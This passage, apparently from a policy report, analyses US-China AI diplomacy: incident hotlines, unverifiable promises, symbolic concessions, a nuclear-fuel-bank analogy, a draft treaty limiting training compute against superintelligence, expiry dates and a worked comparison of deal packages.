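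The value of such a call depends on when it comes. Suppose country A finds software from country B in its missile-warning network and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B put it there deliberately. A phones B, which says it was an accident. An innocent government would say so 95 percent of the time, but a guilty one might say so 80 percent of the time. A should now put the chance of a deliberate attack at

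(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent,

so the denial has hardly helped. Now suppose B phones before A has noticed anything. An innocent government might do so half the time, if it spots its runaway program quickly enough. A guilty one would give away its own attack perhaps 2 percent of the time. The chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1 percent.

But if A expected a call and none came, the chance rises to about 33 percent under the same assumptions. A warning channel can therefore make a crisis worse if one side neglects it, because the other side will draw conclusions from the silence.

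China may not answer a hotline for AI incidents right away. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. For the hotline to work, Chinese officers would need permission to say at once that something had gone wrong.

The red lines could also discourage governments from using the hotline. If only humans may start an attack on nuclear command systems, a government that reports a runaway program would be admitting a breach, so it might prefer to keep quiet. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that a promptly reported incident will not count as a violation.

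Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while the United States divides the subject among several agencies, so even finding the right counterparts for Jiang's hotline would take some work.

### Whether unverifiable promises do harm

A promise that nobody can check may mislead a government that relies on it. For example, the American navy might slow its systems to keep officers involved, believing that China is doing the same. If China is not, the navy could lose the first minutes of a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. Politicians might also cite the Shenzhen understanding to resist calls for stricter rules.

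Lonergan replies that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but that a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. Experience with the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange information about their armed forces, partly supports this. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer. The silence was a warning, though satellites had already shown the troops. Russia did not announce that it would stop sharing data until 2023, a year after it invaded.

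The danger also depends on what a party could gain by breaking a promise. A leader who keeps personal control of nuclear weapons is mostly protecting himself, so the 2024 promise of human control needs little checking. A government whose model has escaped into another country's networks will often gain by saying so before the other side retaliates. But an army that drops human involvement in ordinary combat may win by being faster. The temptation to do so will grow as the machines improve, so neither army should plan on the other keeping a promise to maintain it.

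Talks can also be risky because they can expose a state's weaknesses, the same concern that leads states to keep out inspectors. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is succeeding and failing with AI. Without it, Chu said, the United States could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was arguing for talks, but a Chinese official could take her remarks as a reason to say very little.

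### The wider declarations

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of three other initiatives that appeared in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

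On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

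Independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, but both governments would have to accept them. China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In a joint statement with the Netherlands, China also backed multilateral governance of military AI and continued dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian site El-Balad. China wants chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, which may have been another motive for the statement. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes the UN route unpromising for now.

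### Whether these steps lead to verified limits

Europe offers the best precedent for moving from confidence-building to verified limits. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the two Cold War blocs agreed to notify each other of large military exercises. In Stockholm in 1986, they made the rules stricter and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and that December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which had much more intrusive inspections. The earlier steps gave both sides practice, but Mikhail Gorbachev's new policies probably explain much of the change. By contrast, the Chinese-American maritime talks have run since 1998, with interruptions, and have not produced a limit on either navy.

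The AI talks have not displaced a verified limit so far, because neither government was offering one. They would start to displace one if American or Chinese delegates in Geneva cited Shenzhen as a reason why autonomous weapons need no new law. Another sign would be if summits repeated the same sentence each year while both armies automated more of their decisions.

The two governments could show progress by publishing one text with one definition, bringing their armed forces into the dialogue, or reporting an embarrassing failure before the other side discovered it. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, considers incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups the most practical starting points. Exchanging facts that the other side can confirm, such as the location of a few large data centres, would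 be a more convincing step towards verification, as would jointly testing monitoring equipment. Beijing will probably judge proposals by who gains as well as by safety. Zhao notes that the best-known American proposal to pace AI development, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls for blocking chip sales to China.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a collapse of the truce would show whether the incident channel can keep operating during a dispute over trade.

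## Deals that do not require the refused trade

Trump and Xi could reach their understanding in Shenzhen because neither had to give up an AI system. A negotiator who wants a firmer limit can also try to avoid asking for what the other side refuses to trade. To do this, diplomats have agreed to equal restraint, limited what states do with a weapon, recognised a right that its holder agreed not to use, made a symbolic concession before discussing money, used vague wording, and shared a technology. Each method works against only some refusals.

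### Equal restraint and limits on use

Negotiators can avoid a taboo trade-off by leaving out the payment. Under the INF Treaty, neither superpower paid the other to scrap missiles. Both accepted the same rule, although it required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Each government could tell its public that it had given up a means of defence to remove a threat, which is easier to justify than giving one up for payment.

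Deals are easier to reach when the rule is the same for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnages of battleships but gave Japan only three-fifths as much. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934, after failing to win parity, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An equal limit on AI would be one cap on training runs for both countries. The leading country would still give up more, so an equal cap does not help with a government that is protecting its lead.

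A negotiator can also appeal to a second sacred value. Shapiro (2019), in *Negotiating the Sacred*, distinguishes things that people will never give up from things they hold sacred but would surrender for a pressing moral need. He cites Singapore's government, which acquired religious buildings for urban renewal and reduced opposition by presenting the work as a service to society. A government that would be ashamed to sell its AI programme might similarly agree to limit it to prevent a catastrophe. The public must find the danger credible, though, or it will see the limits only as a loss.

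Limits on use leave the capability in place. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other in battle, and the Geneva Protocol had never required them to destroy the stocks. The human-control rule that Melanie Sisson proposed for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems works the same way. Such a rule suits a government that insists on having a capability, but not campaigners who refuse to permit the use itself because they believe that machines must never choose to kill.

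### Rights that their holders do not exercise

Iran suspended enrichment in 2004 once the Europeans agreed that it had no legal duty to do so. Ireland made a similar arrangement with Britain in the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985. It accepted that Northern Ireland would remain British unless a majority there wanted otherwise, while its constitution still claimed the whole island. Britain kept sovereignty but gave the Irish government a consultative role. Ireland removed the claim in 1999, after voters on both sides of the border had approved a wider settlement.

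An AI treaty could declare that every country is entitled to develop advanced AI for peaceful purposes, and its members could then suspend training above a cap. The declaration would help a government that cares mainly about its standing. It would hurt the other parties if that government later used it to justify resuming training above the cap, as Iran uses Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

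Recognition also fails when it violates the other side's own principles. Anthropic was asked to acknowledge a right the Pentagon said it did not intend to exercise, but doing so would have meant giving the permission Anthropic had refused to give. Atran and Axelrod give the example of headscarves in French state schools. Allowing them would seem a small gesture of respect to most Americans, but many French people believe it would betray the equality on which their republic is founded.

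### Symbolic concessions before money

In 1951 Israel was desperately short of money, but it would not demand compensation directly from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Atran and Axelrod describe how Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did this in parliament that September, after the two sides had negotiated a text both could accept. He acknowledged the immeasurable suffering of the Jews, but added that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them.

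The following year West Germany agreed to provide Israel with goods and payments worth 3 billion marks. Because the speech came first, Israelis could see the money as part of a debt rather than a price for forgiveness, though many still did not. In January 1952 protesters rioted outside the Israeli parliament as it debated the negotiations. Two days later it approved them by only 61 votes to 50.

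A party can make a gesture that requires little sacrifice but means more to the other side. In 1971 an American table tennis team visited China and lost match after match. Few Americans minded, but the sport carried national prestige in China, and the visit helped open relations between the two governments.

Atran and Axelrod also report gestures that failed. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, apologised to the Iraqis abused at Abu Ghraib prison but blamed a few wayward soldiers. Many people in the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences. But she also remarked that its army and courts remained under unelected control, and a former Iranian diplomat said the leadership took this as a call for a coup.

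Adenauer and Rumsfeld qualified their apologies in much the same way, so the qualifications probably don't explain why Adenauer's worked better. A likelier explanation is that Germany had worked out the wording with the people who would receive the apology, and made payments afterward. Atran and Axelrod recommend testing an apology through private channels first, and say that gestures achieve something only if consistent actions follow. They chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases cannot show how often such gestures succeed.

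An American president might, for example, acknowledge that China is entitled to build the most advanced AI. Beijing would have little reason to believe the statement if Washington tightened its chip controls the same week, as it did before the Shenzhen summit.

Symbolic gestures also sway leaders less than their publics. The leaders Atran and Axelrod interviewed treated a symbolic concession only as an opening for talks about material terms. They asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider a two-state solution on the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but wanted changes to Palestinian textbooks as proof of sincerity, and enough land to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Negotiators of AI limits who get past the symbolic obstacle should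 expect similar bargaining over chips and inspections.

### When a costly gesture is worth making

Leaders who make such gestures take risks at home. An extremist assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, two years after he signed a peace treaty with Israel. Eswaran and Neary (2018), in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods*, model when two governments will accept this kind of cost. Before any talks, each decides how much to spend on softening its own public's position. Spending by one side alone achieves nothing. If *k* is the smaller of the two amounts, the chance of a negotiated settlement is

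*P* = 1 − exp(−*λk*),

where *λ* measures how easily the two publics change their minds. A side that would gain *G* from settling instead of fighting wants to spend

*K* = ln(*λG*) ÷ *λ*,

or nothing if *λG* is below 1.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a settlement would gain country A 20 and country B 4. A would like to spend 4.6, for a 90 percent chance of a settlement, but B wants to spend only 1.4, for a 50 percent chance. A has no reason to spend more than B will match, so the chance is at most 50 percent, and it may be lower if each expects the other to spend little. If B's gain falls to 2, B spends nothing and there are no talks, however much A wants them.

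The side with less to gain therefore sets the limit. With an ordinary good, the stronger side could pay the weaker one a little more to settle. The choice of mediator matters for the same reason. A biased mediator reduces what the disfavoured side expects to gain, and if the gain falls too low, that side will not prepare its public for a compromise. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, while Trump rejects global regulation. In this model, an American government that expected UN officials to favour China would have little reason to make a gesture that required sacrifice before going to the UN.

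In the model, each side's gain from a settlement also depends on what it would otherwise spend on the conflict. A country that puts little effort into an AI race saves little by ending it, so it may be less interested in a settlement than the leading countries are.

The weak point is *λ*, because nobody can measure it in advance. Eswaran and Neary attribute the failure of the 2000 Israeli-Palestinian talks at Camp David to a low *λ*, but they infer the low value from the failure itself. They also argue that lexicographic preferences don't describe most people, because some trade-off usually exists.

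### Deliberately vague wording

Vague wording lets each side interpret the same text according to its own values. During the Second World War, the American government promised to accept nothing less than Japan's "unconditional surrender", while the Japanese government insisted on preserving the emperor. Atran and Axelrod describe how Washington kept the phrase but let the emperor keep his title and his liberty. The formal American reply in August 1945 was less explicit. It put the emperor's authority under the Allied commander and left Japan's form of government to the Japanese people, so neither government had to abandon its position in writing. The wording removed an obstacle, but it did not end the war on its own. By then the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan.

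The disagreement may return when the parties apply the text. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments have argued ever since about whether this means all of them. A vague limit on AI would also leave inspectors unsure what to look for. The Shenzhen understanding already has this problem, since neither side has said what it means to involve a human.

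An agreement can more safely be vague about a party's political status than about the limits it sets. Taiwan has not belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it lost its seat at the United Nations, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. International inspectors visit its reactors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. That agreement makes clear what the inspectors should count without settling whether Taiwan is a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island.

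### The nuclear fuel bank and shared AI

Pooled access gives states the benefits of a technology so that they have less reason to build it themselves. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, pledged $50 million for an international reserve of reactor fuel if others contributed $100 million. According to the Arms Control Association, several governments and the European Union provided the money. Sam Nunn, the Initiative's co-chairman, said the reserve would offer countries an alternative to enriching uranium.

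The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill a typical large reactor once or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA's *fully stocked and operational*. Only states that cannot get fuel any other way may buy from it. Buyers must also accept full international safeguards and have no unresolved issues with inspectors, according to TASS's *International Atomic Energy Agency selects Kazakhstan for storing uranium*. They do not have to promise to forgo enrichment. The IAEA describes the bank as consistent with its members' rights to develop nuclear energy, so a government can use it without giving up any claim to those rights.

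The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that nobody had yet asked for the bank's fuel. The bank may still be useful as insurance, but no government appears to have dropped an enrichment programme because of it. Iran, whose programme was one reason the bank was proposed, would not be able to buy from it while inspectors have unanswered questions about its nuclear work.

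In May 2026 Kazakhstan also said it was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if there was a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). But by November Iran was insisting on keeping the uranium in its own country.

Several proposals would share AI in a similar way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that shared resources could attract states that are not at the frontier, and might suit leading states that want more customers. It describes a plan by Trager and others that adds a penalty for staying out. An international organisation would certify countries that enforce common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends training, shared knowledge and resources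 for developing countries, modelled on the assistance programmes of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization.

A supply of AI is harder to guarantee than a supply of fuel, because a supplier can cut off rented computing at once, while a reactor can usually run for a year or more on fuel that has already arrived. An AI bank could hand over a trained model's files, which the supplier could not switch off remotely. But the receiving government would then have the capability itself, and the bank could not take the files back if the government misused them.

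Pooled access could therefore satisfy a government that has refused a limit because it fears its hospitals and businesses would go without AI. It would not satisfy a government that wants to train its own models, just as the offer to enrich uranium in Russia did not satisfy Iran. Nor would it satisfy one that wants to stay ahead of a rival, since the rival would get the same access.

A share in running the pool might help with a party's standing. Shapiro suggests that two countries can jointly own a disputed territory and allow no activity there without both governments' consent. They could run a large data centre on the same terms. Each government could tell its public that it owned the data centre, but would have to accept that the other could stop the work done there.

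### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement and accept the same limits.

| Size of training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
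| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the working speed assumed earlier. Better algorithms would undermine the cap, so governments would also ban research that advances general AI, and approved runs could use only methods on an agreed list.

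Both countries would give up a great deal. The upper limit on training compute is below what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so neither could train a new frontier model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead. Each country would also let the other's inspectors read the training code and data for its mid-sized runs. In return, each would get the same assurance about its rival and an equal vote.

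Companies everywhere could keep their chips and continue running existing models at monitored sites. The draft also allows exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and small training runs would continue unsupervised. A government that mainly wants access to AI would therefore lose little at first, though it would miss out on the better models that would otherwise have followed.

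The draft is much less accommodating about the standing of other states. A council of the United States and China would run the agreement. The two countries could admit other members, but they could still amend the agreement by themselves. Other states could only make recommendations. American and Chinese inspectors would approve mid-sized training runs in France or India too. India has stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India might well object to this agreement on similar grounds.

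Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, even in a country outside the agreement.

The draft includes a six-stage path that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical. Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, notify each other of large training runs and start pooling resources so that other countries have less need for their own programmes. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth they would implement the agreement. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence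 under supervision.

The early stages resemble what the two governments have already begun, and they require neither to give up any capability. But a government that will never accept the fourth stage may refuse the first because it could lead to the fourth. Turkey raised a similar concern in Geneva, where it accepted a text on autonomous weapons only after stating that the text must not become the basis for a binding one.

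### Whether an expiry date helps

The draft agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but before leaving it would have to send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them. This rule would make a sudden breakout harder. A government that wants to protect its ability to train AI also could not regain that ability by leaving, so the right to withdraw would be worth little to it.

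Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares possible conditions for ending such limits. He judges each condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether the parties can tell when they have met it, how much freedom it leaves each state and whether past treaties have used it. A fixed date is clear and has precedent, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research tracks danger better but is harder to judge. If the condition is a period without accidents, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident.

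Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

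An expiry date seems to make some limits easier to accept. Italy and West Germany objected to an unlimited ban on acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995. In the Iranian polls described earlier, respondents were also more willing to accept a suspension of enrichment than a permanent end to it.

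A temporary limit also lets a party postpone a claim without abandoning it. Hamas leaders have proposed a truce with Israel that both sides could renew indefinitely, without recognising Israel. According to Atran and Axelrod, Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security service, thought such a truce could allow dialogue if it ruled out preparations for an attack and left future recognition open. Many Israelis believed that Hamas would use the truce to prepare for war.

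The other side may therefore find a limit with an expiry date harder to accept. When Trump took the United States out of the Iranian nuclear deal in 2018, he cited its expiry dates as one reason. Finke warns that AI developers could also use the last months of an agreement to prepare large training runs, and in Gan's model the later months of a pause are already harder to monitor.

Whether a party with a sacred value can accept a temporary limit depends on what the value covers. A government that believes it must always be able to train frontier models would find a five-year ban on training as unacceptable as a fifty-year one. But if it believes only that it must not lose this ability permanently, it can accept the five-year ban, provided it keeps its chips and engineers.

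### Three packages for one government

Suppose country A ranks deals first by whether it can still train large AI models without another government's permission. It uses money and security, which it values together in billions of dollars, only to choose between deals that are equal in that respect. Country B is considering three offers.

1. B pays A $100 billion to dismantle its large data centres.
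2. Both countries cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors count their chips and check usage records. A values the added security at $12 billion, but expects monitoring to cost it $1 billion and the exposure of secrets $4 billion, so it gains $7 billion.
3. Both promise that only a human may start a cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems. A would gain $3 billion if B kept the promise and lose $1 billion if B broke it. A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B will keep it, so the promise is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = $2 billion.

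| Package | Keeps independent training | Money and security ($ billion) | A's answer | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Yes | 0 | – | – |
| Cash for dismantling | No | +100 | Refuses | Mostly, except for hidden sites |
| Equal caps with inspection | Yes | +7 | Accepts | Mostly, except for hidden sites |
| Ban on one use | Yes | +2 | Accepts | Hardly at all |

A would refuse even $1 trillion to dismantle its data centres, whereas a government that valued its independent training at $80 billion would accept the $100 billion and come out $20 billion ahead. Only the equal caps are both acceptable to A and reasonably easy to verify.

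That result depends on the terms. If inspections exposed secrets worth $13 billion instead of $4 billion, the caps would leave A $2 billion worse off than no deal, and only the promise about cyberattacks would remain in the deal. B might then replace some of the inspectors with power meters outside the data centres. If this cut A's loss from exposed secrets to $1 billion, A would gain $10 billion from the caps, although B would be less certain that A was complying.

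A might also rank packages by how likely each one is to let it keep its independent training. Suppose that without a deal, there is a 5 percent chance that B will sabotage A's data centres. If inspections taught B enough to raise that chance to 6 percent, A would refuse the caps regardless of the deal's other benefits. If the deal eased the rivalry and lowered the chance to 3 percent, A would accept the caps even at a financial loss.

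Whether A accepts a cap depends mostly on its level. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations, A can still train large models on its own authority. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, it would need a special exception to train anything above 10²⁴ operations, and B's inspectors could veto runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The rule would be the same for both countries, but A would lose what it ranks first, so it would refuse those limits as it refuses the cash.
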